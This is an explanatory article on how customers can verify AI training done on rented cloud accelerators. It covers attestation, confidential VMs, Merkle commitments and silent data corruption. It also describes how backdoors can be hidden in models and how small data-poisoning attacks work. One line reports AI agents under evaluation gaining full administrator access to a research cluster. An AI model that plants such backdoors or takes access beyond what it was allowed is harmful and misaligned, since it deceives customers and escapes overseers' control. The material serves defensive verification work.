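# Verifying AI training on rented cloud hardware: attestation, reproducible runs and the auditing of proprietary chips

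## What it means for a remote machine to run the intended training

Training a large AI model can occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks, and many developers rent those chips rather than buy them. The chips are accelerators, built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as NVIDIA's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. A developer (the customer) writes training code, uploads it with a dataset to machines that a company such as Amazon or Google (the provider) owns and runs, and later downloads the result. Verifying training on rented hardware means establishing that the provider's machines carried out the training the customer ordered. Verification draws on cryptography, computer security and the study of numerical error.

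At the end of such a job, the customer has a file of weights (the numbers the model learned), a bill, and usually a log of the loss (the model's error on its training data) falling over time. The provider's machines produced all of these, but none of them is the computation itself. The customer also cannot work out from the weights what computation produced them. Aguirre and Millet (2024) point out in *Verifiable Training of AI Models* that an auditor generally cannot tell whether given weights resulted from given inputs, partly because a second run on the same inputs tends to produce different weights.

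### Training steps and faithful runs

Training is a long chain of small updates. In each one, the machine takes a batch of data, works out how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly (the gradient), and moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Most training methods also carry along running averages of past gradients, called the optimizer state. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, write one training step as

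f(θᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ) = (θᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁)

where θ stands for the weights, s for the optimizer state and d for the batch of data. The function f contains everything the customer declared about the update, such as the shape of the network and the learning rate. Liu and Sharma then count the invalid transitions in a run, meaning the steps where the recorded next state differs from what f gives. A faithful run has none, and it also starts from the state that the customer specified and uses the customer's batches in the specified order. Without that last condition, a provider could apply f perfectly to the wrong data and every transition would still pass.

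A model with a single weight shows why the optimizer state belongs in the definition. Suppose the weight is 1.00, the optimizer's running average of gradients is 0.50, and the next batch gives a gradient of 0.20. The optimizer multiplies the old average by 0.9, adds the gradient, and subtracts a tenth of the result from the weight. The new average is 0.65 and the new weight is 0.935. A provider that lost the running average in a crash and restarted it at zero would get a new weight of 0.98 from the same starting weight, batch and code. A checkpoint, the saved copy from which training can resume, therefore has to hold more than the weights. AdamW, a common optimizer, keeps two extra numbers per weight, so a full checkpoint of a model with 8 billion weights holds about 24 billion numbers. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) also saves the order of the batches and the state of any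 random changes to the training examples.

The equation is stricter than real hardware allows, because two honest accelerators may add the same numbers in different orders and round differently. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by defining a set of honest runs, which includes every run that follows the declared task on supported hardware, even if the numbers differ slightly. The declared task specifies the starting checkpoint, dataset, number of steps, batch schedule, source of randomness and numerical precision. The provider is free to choose anything the customer leaves unspecified, so if the order doesn't set the precision, a provider that computes at lower precision to save time hasn't violated it.

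### From the order to the silicon

The customer writes f as a few hundred or a few thousand lines of code, and a chip executes it as electrical operations. A change in any of the several layers between the code and those operations can change the weights.

| Layer | What it does | Who controls it on a rented virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Supplies the examples | The customer prepares it; the provider's disks usually hold it |
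| Training code | Defines the model and the update | The customer |
| Framework (PyTorch, JAX) | Turns the code into operations on arrays | The customer picks the version; outside developers write it |
| Compiler (XLA for TPUs) | Turns those operations into chip instructions | The customer usually picks the version; the chip's designer often writes it |
| Driver | Passes work from the operating system to the chip | Usually the customer's system loads it; the chip's designer writes it |
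| Firmware | Runs inside the chip and the mainboard | The provider and the manufacturers |
| Chip | Does the arithmetic | The provider owns it; NVIDIA, Google or Amazon designed it |
| Network | Carries gradients and weights between chips | The provider |

AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* divides responsibility for this stack between Amazon and the customer. Amazon controls everything from the building up to the host operating system and the virtualization layer, the software that divides one physical computer into several rented ones. A customer who rents a plain virtual machine manages the operating system inside it and all the software above. In more packaged services, the provider manages more of the stack. At the far end are fine-tuning services, which further train an existing model. Their customers supply only data and settings and may never see the weights. *Trusting What You Cannot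 See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents an auditing method designed for that case.

According to Google Cloud's *TPU architecture*, a TPU customer gets full administrator rights on a virtual machine attached to the chip. The virtual machine feeds data into one queue and reads results from another, but the computation between the queues runs on Google's chip, outside the virtual machine. The chips in a large system also exchange data directly, bypassing the host processor, so part of a training run's traffic never passes through that virtual machine.

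Administrator rights inside a virtual machine also give the customer limited protection, because whoever controls the host of an ordinary virtual machine can read and overwrite its memory. Attestation, a signed report from the hardware about the software it has started, is one attempt to give the customer evidence from outside the virtual machine.

### Integrity, confidentiality, provenance and correctness

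A run is faithful, or has integrity, if the machine did the right computation on the right data. People often use "secure" to mean this and three other things.

Confidentiality means that nobody else saw the data, code or weights. Neither confidentiality nor integrity guarantees the other. A provider can train a model exactly as ordered but keep a copy of the dataset, and a run on a sealed machine can stay fully confidential but use the wrong learning rate. Su and colleagues offer only integrity. When part of a run is disputed, the provider has to give their checking committee the data needed to repeat it, and they do not promise privacy at that point.

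Provenance is a record of what went into a model. Aguirre and Millet describe a prototype that uses a security chip found in most servers to bind a fine-tuned model to the code and data used to produce it. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a similar system, in which a verifier compares the hashes (digital fingerprints) of a model and its dataset with those recorded during training. Such a record can show that training used nothing unlisted. Aguirre and Millet also write that a verifier could confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, meaning hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. That claim seems too strong, because they concede that the project does not yet detect poisoned datasets. If the listed data contains a backdoor, the record will be accurate but the model will still be compromised.

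Correctness means that the code does what its author intended, and it can fail without the provider being at fault. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes two correctness failures from August 2025, both in serving models to users rather than in training. In one, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to its own TPU servers, and its model Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. In the other, new code triggered a dormant bug in the TPU compiler, and an operation that should pick the most probable next words sometimes returned completely wrong results.

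The first case is purely a matter of correctness, but the second depends on how f is defined. If the customer declared f as source code, the compiler broke the integrity of the computation. If f is the compiled program, the chips ran it faithfully and the program was wrong. Liu and Sharma take f from a partly compiled form of the training program, so any mistake made before that stage of compilation becomes part of what they verify.

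### Providers that fail and providers that cheat

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, describe the parties to a dispute. Besides the customer and the provider, there may be an auditor with enough computing power to repeat the training, and a judge who can repeat only a small part of it and decides who is right. What the auditor should look for depends on what has gone wrong with the provider.

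A remote machine may fail to run the intended training because its chips are faulty. Silent data corruption occurs when hardware computes a wrong result without raising an error. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), from Harvard and Amazon, trained identical models on healthy cloud machines and on fifteen that had failed the operator's tests for silent data corruption. The healthy machines' results matched one another bit for bit. On the worst of the fifteen, nearly 3% of the values output by one type of layer were wrong. Three machines showed no errors in that test but did in another. During pretraining, the loss on the faulty machines stayed close to that on the healthy machine, while the weights drifted away from the healthy machine's weights. Some of the fifteen had initially passed their checks and failed only after a period of training,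 so passing at the start gives limited assurance. Google has estimated that silent data corruption occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini models.

Errors may not be visible in the training log. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) injected errors into two small language models. Errors in the values that determine which earlier words the model attends to barely changed the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end of training.

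Other providers cut costs on purpose. Jin and colleagues describe a customer who pays for three passes over 100,000 examples and receives a model trained for one pass over 50,000, a sixth of the work. The evidence that this sort of thing happens comes from a related business, reselling access to finished models. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested twenty resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They flagged seven of the ten cheap resellers and two of the ten others because their answers differed from those of the official service. The sample was not random, and the test cannot identify which model produced the answers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports a service sold as GPT-5, at the official price, whose answers matched the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a low-cost open model.

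This does not readily extend to the large cloud providers. A company that rents out machines by the hour gains little by skipping steps in a program that the customer started, since it bills for the time either way. A provider has more reason to skip steps when the customer pays for a finished job and never sees the machine.

A malicious provider wants to change the model rather than save money. Srivastava and colleagues imagine an education start-up that pays for fine-tuning and gets back a model with a political slant that appears only for certain prompts. An honest provider can also be infiltrated. In another of Jin and colleagues' scenarios, a single employee adds backdoor examples to the training set and removes them after training.

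The choice of defence depends on whether the threat is the provider, an intruder or a defective chip. Su and colleagues rely partly on a deposit that the provider forfeits if caught, and they assume participants who maximise their expected payoff. That should work on a company that weighs its costs, but an intruder doesn't lose the deposit, and a defective chip doesn't respond to incentives.

Much of the published work, including that of Liu and Sharma, Aguirre and Millet, and Nguyen and colleagues, deals with a developer who must convince an outsider about how a model was made. The outsider may lack the code and the data, and the developer may want to keep them private. A cloud customer already has both, which removes much of the need for secrecy and makes it possible to repeat parts of the run (replay) and compare the results. The customer also controls the training script and the data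 pipeline at the top of the stack, which Liu and Sharma assume the attacker controls, so the customer has to worry about the layers underneath.

### Hashes, signatures, commitments and Merkle trees

Nearly every verification scheme uses the same few cryptographic tools. One is the hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string. For a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files that give the same string. With SHA-256, a standard hash function, the word "hello" gives a string that starts with 2cf24dba, and "Hello" gives one that starts with 185f8db3. A customer can hash a dataset before uploading it, hash the copy on the rented machine, and compare the two strings to see whether even a single character has changed.

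A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If a provider signs the hash of the final weights, it cannot later deny having delivered them. The signature shows who vouched for the file, but not whether that party was telling the truth.

A commitment fixes data before anyone asks to see it. Suppose that on Monday the provider sends the customer the hash of the checkpoint at step 500, and on Tuesday the customer asks for the checkpoint itself. The provider cannot substitute a different one, because its hash would not match.

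Long runs produce many checkpoints, and the provider can commit to all of them with one hash by building a Merkle tree. With four checkpoints, the provider hashes each to get h₁ to h₄, then hashes h₁ and h₂ together to get h₁₂, and h₃ and h₄ together to get h₃₄. It hashes those two results into a single root, which it sends to the customer. To show later that the third checkpoint was in the tree, it sends that checkpoint along with h₄ and h₁₂, and the customer can recompute the root. This proof takes two extra hashes for four checkpoints and about twenty for a million. Nguyen and colleagues publish one root for each epoch, or full pass over the data.

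A provider could still invent all four checkpoints, hash them, sign the root and pass every check so far. In ordinary cloud storage, the owner of a file hashes it before handing it over, but in training the provider produces the checkpoints and so also computes their hashes. Jin and colleagues therefore use hashes only to check that the stored record is intact, and rerun parts of the training to test whether the provider honestly computed each checkpoint from the one before. They anchor the chain in two things the provider cannot change afterwards: a hash of the starting model, published before any contract exists, and the training data, which customers can hash themselves.

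## Why testing the finished model is not enough

A customer might reasonably test only the finished model and ignore how the provider trained it. If the model answers well and gets the scores the customer expected, what happened on the chips may seem to matter little.

Suppose a provider alters ten of a run's 100,000 training steps. The customer tests the finished model on every available benchmark (a standard set of test questions with known answers), and it scores exactly the same as a faithfully trained model would have.

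The customer can use those scores to put a likely upper limit on how often the model misbehaves. If it misbehaves on a share p of inputs, the probability that n randomly chosen test inputs all miss the misbehaviour is (1 − p)ⁿ. A customer who runs 10,000 such tests without a failure can be 95% confident that the model misbehaves on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 inputs of that kind.

A backdoor can depend on an input that nobody would try by chance. There are about 95 million billion strings of twelve lower-case letters, and a customer who tested a million every second would need about 3,000 years to try them all. If the ten altered steps trained the model to respond to one such string, the benchmarks would almost certainly miss it. Even a cryptographic certificate that the model really achieved its benchmark scores would not show how it responds to that string.

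Su and colleagues built an attack with a similar effect. Their simulated provider pushed the gradients in a chosen direction during training, which changed the model's predictions on selected inputs but barely changed its overall benchmark scores.

Altering ten training steps out of 100,000 can also do as much damage as altering ten thousand, and the ten are hard to find by spot checks. In an honest step, the update rule limits how far the weights move, but a provider that ignores the rule can record any weights as the result of a single step, including those of a different model.

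### Undetectable backdoors

A customer who receives the weights can also look inside the model, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that for some kinds of model this doesn't help. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) to decide which loans to approve and which to refuse. The firm plans to secretly sell applicants instructions for changing a few digits of the amount they request so that the classifier always approves the loan.

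The formal definition compares an honest training procedure, which returns a classifier h, with a dishonest one, which returns a classifier h̃ and a secret key. Anyone with the key can take any input x and find a very similar input x′ that h̃ puts in the opposite category. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell h̃ from h noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, a usual standard in cryptography. Undetectability therefore depends on assumptions about which problems are hard to solve.

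The strength of the guarantee depends on what the customer can see. If the customer can only feed in inputs and read the outputs (black-box access), the firm can backdoor any classifier. It adds a component that treats part of each input as a message and another part as a digital signature, and that overrides the classifier's answer when the signature is valid. Only the firm can produce valid signatures. Like digital signatures themselves, the proof depends on the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. A customer who reads the weights may notice the signature checker, because the construction doesn't disguise it, but still cannot find an input that sets off the backdoor.

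With white-box access, the customer sees the architecture, every weight and the training data. Here Goldwasser and colleagues have proofs only for small, simple networks with one hidden layer. The training procedure draws the weights of that layer at random and then learns only how to combine its outputs. One version computes

h(x) = sgn( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

where the gᵢ are random directions, the bᵢ are random offsets, the wᵢ are the learned output weights, and sgn takes the sign of the total. The dishonest firm draws the gᵢ from a distribution that looks like the proper one but contains a hidden pattern. Adding the key to an input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign. If three terms contribute −0.8, 0.6 and −0.5, the total is −0.7 and the bank refuses the loan. With the key added, the total is about +0.7 and the bank approves it.

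The customer would have to solve a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors to tell the doctored directions from unaltered ones. This problem is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) on which encryption designed to resist quantum computers is also based. A similar construction works for neural networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. It relies on the assumption that the planted clique problem, which involves finding a group of points all connected to one another hidden in a large random graph, cannot be solved efficiently.

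In the white-box constructions, the provider runs the correct algorithm on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers. If the provider chooses those numbers, a customer could therefore verify every training step and still accept a backdoored model. Customers who write their own training code can fairly easily remedy this by choosing the random numbers themselves and including them in the order. The check on the run then has to confirm that the machine used them.

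These results don't prove that someone can hide a backdoor in a large language model from a customer who inspects the weights. Developers train all the layers of such a model, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors could survive that. They do show that anyone can add a layer to a network and rewrite it so that further training has no effect. A customer who tried to remove a backdoor by further training might therefore fail, although the unchanged weights would be a clue to the tampering.

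A more recent result favours the defender. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can plant a backdoor only through the labels on some of the training data. The attack works only if the training procedure learns from those labels which inputs are triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it. Kaneko tested this on language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using triggers that depended on a secret key. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the key was easy to learn, and both did no better than chance when it was hard.

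This is useful against an outsider who can only plant bad examples in a dataset. The defender still needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, which usually come from adversarial testing or from investigating an incident. The result also does not cover attackers who control the randomness of training or write to the weights directly, and a provider may be able to do both.

### How few poisoned documents are enough

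A provider can use a simpler method than hidden lattice problems, such as poisoning the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. They wanted each model to produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

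The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents were about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. Without the trigger the model still refused, and it did about as well on standard benchmarks as a model fine-tuned on clean data.

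Suppose the 13-billion-weight model trains on batches of 4 million tokens, which gives a run of 65,000 steps. If the 250 documents were scattered at random, they would land in about 250 of those steps, or one in 260. They would make up only 0.04% of each affected batch, so each affected step would look almost exactly like a step without any of these documents.

That is still far more than one altered step in ten thousand, which would be six or seven steps in this run. Packing the poison into fewer steps might not work as well. In a smaller experiment, Souly and colleagues found that the attack took more poisoned examples in total when they were concentrated in dense batches. They suspect that a model has to see the poison over several successive updates. So poisoned data alone might not be enough for the provider in the thought experiment, who would then have to tamper with the weights.

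These findings have other limits. The behaviours were simple, and further training on clean data slowly weakened the one backdoor the team tested for persistence. The team also did not check whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the safety training that normally follows. This gap matters less if the provider also runs the safety training, since the provider can add the poison then.

Hashing the stored dataset would not reveal a provider that swapped in a few hundred documents between the disk and the chip.

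### Faulty chips

The weights can also be wrong without anyone being dishonest. Google and Meta have both run into silent data corruption. Ma and colleagues note that Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to it during 54 days of training Llama 3, a count that excludes any errors Meta didn't notice.

Besides their pretraining runs, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on healthy and faulty machines and tested the results on multiple-choice questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the test sets and, in brackets, the percentage of answers that differed from the healthy machine's.

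| Machine | CosmosQA | MathQA | OpenbookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 90.79 | 37.22 | 83.80 |
| Healthy, training data in another order | 89.50 (6.70) | 38.83 (56.75) | 86.30 (18.70) |
| Faulty machine 4 | 90.32 (5.59) | 36.42 (37.76) | 84.30 (16.60) |
| Faulty machine 6 | 0.00 (100.00) | 36.92 (36.82) | 84.70 (16.30) |
| Faulty machine 11 | 90.61 (4.54) | 36.82 (38.53) | 87.10 (15.60) |

The model trained on faulty machine 11 scored more than three points higher on OpenbookQA than the model trained on the healthy machine. A customer who judged only by that score would have preferred the model from the broken hardware. The two models gave different answers to about one question in six, but that wouldn't have raised suspicion either, since shuffling the training data changed slightly more answers.

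The timing of a sudden jump in loss can greatly affect a model's final score. On CosmosQA, the loss jumped during fine-tuning on machines 4 and 6. The model on machine 4 had time to recover and ended with a normal score, but on machine 6 the jump came near the end and the model scored zero.

In pretraining, the weights on most of the faulty machines drifted away from the healthy machine's at similar rates, although some machines made far more errors than others. One faulty machine ran without error for 450 steps, and then its weights quickly began to diverge. Ma and colleagues think that an error puts the run on a slightly different path and that ordinary training then widens the gap. If so, the distance between two sets of final weights is a poor guide to how much went wrong.

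Engineers have several ways to catch these errors during the run. Ma and colleagues found checksums on the matrix multiplications unreliable and concluded that repeating some of the computation may be the best method. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, look for suspicious updates and repeat the latest step when they find one. This worked well on models with up to 1.3 billion weights. Xia and colleagues recompute only the part of the attention calculation where errors do lasting damage, and use safeguards that need less computation elsewhere. On two small models, their method kept training close to an error-free run and increased the running time by 1.65% to 6.76%.

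These methods are meant to catch accidents. The provider usually controls the hardware they run on, and a provider that wanted to change the model could switch them off or keep its changes too small for them to detect.

### A fault that evaluations missed

Anthropic's 2025 postmortem is evidence of how well a skilled developer can spot a fault from a model's behaviour. The faults were in inference (running a finished model to answer users), not training, so the weights themselves were fine. Besides the faulty TPU configuration and the compiler bug, a third fault sent some requests to the wrong type of server. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August, and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

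Anthropic had benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics, and it tried changes on small groups of servers first. None of these detected the degradation users were reporting. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, and that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations. It opened an investigation only in late August, after complaints built up.

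The compiler bug was particularly hard to pin down. Some operations ran at 16-bit precision and others at 32-bit, so different parts of the program could compute different results for which next word was most probable. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround, which also hid a deeper bug in how the program picked out the most probable words. The deeper bug surfaced when they removed the workaround in August 2025. It came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on.

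Anthropic could fix its service by rolling back the software, but a rollback would not remove the effects of a compiler error during training, because they would be in the weights.

The threat can also come from the customer's side. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

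### What loss curves and evaluations do catch

Most of these examples involve small or contrived deviations, and a large one would often show. Nobody would accept the CosmosQA model that got every question wrong. Altenbernd and colleagues found that hardware faults can cause visible spikes in the loss and gradient size, or fill the calculation with values that aren't numbers. A provider that did a sixth of the training it was paid for would probably deliver a noticeably weaker model, at least to a customer who knew what to expect. Tests also cost little compared with training, so there is little reason to skip them.

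Testing the finished model can't reveal a deviation whose effect is smaller than the ordinary variation between honest runs. In the table above, shuffling the data alone moved the healthy machine's scores by 1.3, 1.6 and 2.5 points. A customer with one finished model can't tell whether a score is a point low because of a fault or by chance. Several comparison runs would give a better idea of the normal range, but each costs as much as the original, and few customers will pay to train a large model three times. In research there may be no expected score, because the customer is training the model to find out how it will behave.

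The provider's machines also calculate the loss curves, so a dishonest provider could make up a smooth, plausible one. To check, the customer can download some of the checkpoints and measure their loss on a computer it trusts, using text the provider has never seen. This would expose an invented curve or a badly undertrained model, but not a backdoor with a secret trigger, because the backdoor may leave the loss on ordinary text unchanged.

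## How a machine attests to what it is running

Tests of a finished model can miss small changes to its training, so a customer may also want evidence about the machine used for training. Attestation provides some of this evidence. The machine's hardware hashes the software it starts and signs the hashes, called measurements, with a key that the machine's operator cannot read. The customer compares the measurements with the expected ones and, if they match, hands over the data.

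Attestation would be of little use if the operator could change the software right after the hardware had hashed it. It therefore usually comes with a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that the hardware isolates from the machine's operator. A confidential virtual machine is a whole virtual machine that runs inside a TEE. The processor encrypts its memory with keys that the host's software never holds, and detects tampering with that memory. Intel's version is called Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes how NVIDIA extended the idea to GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and then to Blackwell.

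### From a key in the chip to a key for the data

Google Cloud rents out a confidential virtual machine with an Intel processor and one H100, which it advertises for both training and inference in *From clicks to clusters*. The Greek security company CENSUS tested an early version, and its *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) describes the attestation procedure in detail.

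Attestation depends on secrets that manufacturers put in the chips. Intel fuses two into each processor. It keeps a copy of the first so that it can identify the processor later. The machine uses the second, which Intel does not keep, to derive the key that signs its reports. NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each Blackwell GPU and says that software never has access to it.

When the virtual machine starts, the hardware records a hash of its firmware, the first software to run, in a register called MRTD. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*, the hashes of everything that loads afterwards go into four more registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3. Software can add to these four but cannot overwrite them. Each addition replaces the old value R with

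R′ = H(R ‖ m)

where m is the hash of the new piece of software, ‖ joins two strings and H is a hash function. Suppose an honest start-up loads kernel a and then settings b, so that the register ends at H(H(0 ‖ a) ‖ b). A provider that loads kernel c instead gets H(0 ‖ c). To hide the switch, it would have to find something to add that brings the register back to the expected value, which is infeasible with a good hash function.

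The customer then sends a nonce, a random number that nobody has used before. Without it, the provider could save a good report, load different software and send the old report again. A program inside the virtual machine puts the nonce into a 64-byte field of the report, and the hardware fills in the measurements. This report can be checked only on the same machine, so a small Intel-signed program called the quoting enclave, which runs outside the virtual machine, turns it into a signed version that outsiders can verify.

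A chain of certificates shows whose key signed the report. Intel's root certificate certifies an intermediate certificate, which certifies a key for that particular processor. The processor's key then certifies the key that signed the report. To check the chain, the customer needs only a genuine copy of Intel's root certificate and an up-to-date list of revoked certificates. This assumes that nobody has extracted a signing key from a chip, since anyone who holds one can forge reports.

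The GPU produces its own signed report on its firmware and settings. NVIDIA offers three services for checking this report. The first publishes reference values, the hashes that a genuine GPU should report for each version of its software. The second gives the current status of a GPU's certificate. The third, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, compares a report with the reference values and returns a signed verdict, called a token.

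Intel runs a similar service for its processors, called Trust Authority, but customers can also check Intel's reports themselves. Customers who use the service have to trust it as well as the hardware. CENSUS advises comparing the service's token with the original report, and reported a bug in the service that it found during its tests. Google also offers a checking service, but Google's check of its own machines is of little use to a customer who wants protection from Google.

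The customer encrypts the dataset before uploading it, and a key broker (a small server outside the provider's control) gives the decryption key only to a virtual machine whose attestation report passes every check. CENSUS compares this with sealing the key inside the virtual machine, so that only the same software can recover it. Sealing doesn't depend on a network connection, but the customer can't withdraw the key later.

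The release rules are easy to get wrong. The security consultancy NCC Group (2025) reviewed Confidential Space, Google's packaged service for running software in confidential virtual machines, and found that if customers left one check out of their rules, a debugging version of the system could access their resources.

The trained weights also need protection on their way back to the customer, because a provider could attest an honest virtual machine and then deliver weights from somewhere else. To prevent this, the virtual machine can create a new pair of keys at start-up and put a hash of the public key in the attestation report, next to the nonce. The customer then accepts only weights signed with the matching private key.

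### Tying the GPU to the processor

Intel (2026) warns in its Trust Authority documentation that a GPU is not a complete trusted execution environment (TEE) on its own. Only the GPU's report covers the chip that does most of the arithmetic, and only the CPU's report covers the program that sends work to that chip.

Checking the processor's and GPU's reports separately is still not enough. Suppose a provider has a genuine H100 in confidential mode and another accelerator with altered firmware. The provider connects the altered accelerator to the customer's virtual machine and passes the customer's nonce to the H100. The customer receives valid reports from a processor and a GPU that aren't working together. A nonce shared by both reports proves that they are fresh, but not which GPU the virtual machine is using.

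The NVIDIA driver normally provides the missing connection. It runs inside the confidential virtual machine, sets up an encrypted session with the GPU and requests the GPU's signed measurements. A tampered driver could break the connection, and CENSUS points out that the GPU's report would not reveal the tampering. That report covers the firmware the driver loads onto the GPU, but not the driver itself, so the processor's measurements have to cover the driver. Google recommends Secure Boot, which lets the machine load only drivers that the maker of the operating system has signed.

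Intel's composite attestation gathers both kinds of evidence in one request, for up to eight GPUs. Intel checks the processor's report, forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service and puts both results in one signed token. This is convenient, and it stops a customer from forgetting to check either the processor or the GPUs. But even if both checks pass, the token could still describe two unconnected devices, unless the software that collected the evidence is measured and links them.

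*EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) defines a common format for composite results on Microsoft's Azure cloud. It is a draft, not a standard, written by people at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA and submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force. One field in the token records whether all the components are provably bound to each other, as "true", "false" or "unknown". The customer is supposed to release secrets only if every component passes and all are bound. The field is optional, so a customer who depends on it should refuse a token that lacks it.

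On a strict reading, the draft doesn't cover ordinary multi-GPU training. It assumes that GPUs do not share confidential data over direct links such as NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between GPUs. When several GPUs train one model, they usually exchange gradients over NVLink at every step, and those gradients depend on the confidential data. The draft also assumes that the set of components stays fixed after start-up, and adding a GPU requires a new attestation. Nertney and Gilson (2026), two NVIDIA engineers, listed among the difficulties they had run into the problem of binding separate components together to prevent relay and substitution.

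CENSUS had to link the processor's attestation to the GPU's itself. In April 2025, Intel's composite attestation did not work on Google Cloud because of compatibility problems, although the processor and the GPU could each be attested separately. CENSUS used a small custom server inside the virtual machine, which created a certificate and put the certificate's hash and the client's nonce into Intel's report. The client checked that report and opened an encrypted connection using the same certificate. It used this connection to request the GPU's attestation and later to upload the job.

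This ties the two attestations to the same server, which is probably the best a customer could do at the time. It also places a good deal of trust in the server's code, because the server chose the nonce for the GPU and checked whether the GPU was in confidential mode. The client can rely on those checks only if the processor's measurements include the server program.

CENSUS concluded that attestation and isolation generally worked as intended. But setting them up was fragile, and an NVIDIA driver newer than the one in the deployment guide crashed the virtual machine. Google currently warns in its documentation that GPU attestation may fail with a mismatched measurement, and that customers then have to stop the machine completely and start it again. So a failed check isn't always a sign of tampering, and customers may learn to ignore failures.

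### A small fine-tuning job

Suppose a customer wants to fine-tune a model with 8 billion weights on 20,000 examples, on one H100 in Google Cloud. The customer first builds a disk image containing the operating system, the NVIDIA driver, PyTorch, the training script and a settings file. The settings file fixes the learning rate, the number of passes, the order of the data and the random seed. The seed matters because some backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues constructed tamper only with the random numbers.

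Before uploading anything, the customer computes four hashes:

- the root of a Merkle tree over every block of the disk image
- a bundle of the Linux kernel, its start-up files and its start-up options, which include that root
- the dataset
- the starting checkpoint

The kernel checks each disk block against the Merkle tree when it reads the block. The training script contains the expected hashes of the dataset and the checkpoint, and it stops if either hash doesn't match. The dataset and the checkpoint are encrypted, and the customer's key broker holds the key.

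The processor's report then contains a measurement of the TDX module (the Intel software that keeps the host out of the virtual machine), the firmware's hash in MRTD, the four RTMR registers, a flag for debugging mode, and the field with the nonce and the hash of the virtual machine's public key. CENSUS found it could predict RTMR1 exactly from a kernel bundle like this one. The GPU token contains the GPU's model, its driver and firmware versions, its debugging status, the nonce, and the results of checking its signature, certificates and measurements. In Intel's sample token for a Blackwell GPU, the driver is version 590.48.01 and debugging is disabled.

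The table shows what happens if exactly one thing is different.

| Single change | What catches it |
|---|---|
| The provider starts different firmware | MRTD doesn't match its reference value |
| The provider changes the kernel or its options | RTMR1 doesn't match |
| The provider edits one line of the training script | The kernel refuses to read the altered block |
| The provider edits the script and replaces the Merkle root as well | RTMR1 doesn't match, because the root is in the kernel's options |
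| The provider alters one training example | The script computes a different dataset hash and stops |
| The provider substitutes another starting checkpoint | The script computes a different checkpoint hash and stops |
| The provider turns on debugging, which opens the memory to the host | The debugging flag in the report |
| The provider sends an old report | The nonce doesn't match |
| The GPU runs altered firmware | The GPU's measurements don't match NVIDIA's reference values |
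| The provider swaps the finished weights | The signature on the weights is invalid |
| The customer's script has the wrong loss function | Nothing |
| The script downloads a library after start-up, and someone has altered it | Nothing, unless the script checks its hash |
| The GPU makes arithmetic errors | Nothing |

The report doesn't include the dataset's hash. It shows that the right script started, and the customer relies on that script to reject the wrong data. Alternatively, the script could add the hash to RTMR3, which Google leaves open for the customer's own measurements. The customer would then need to request a second report after the hash was added.

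With Confidential Space, customers package the training program as a container instead of having to build a whole disk image, and the token includes the container's hash. Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions* shows how to write a rule that gives only that container access to the data. The token also lists the arguments and environment variables that the container started with, according to Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims*. The rule should cover these too, because otherwise someone could start an unchanged container with a different learning rate and the hash would still match.

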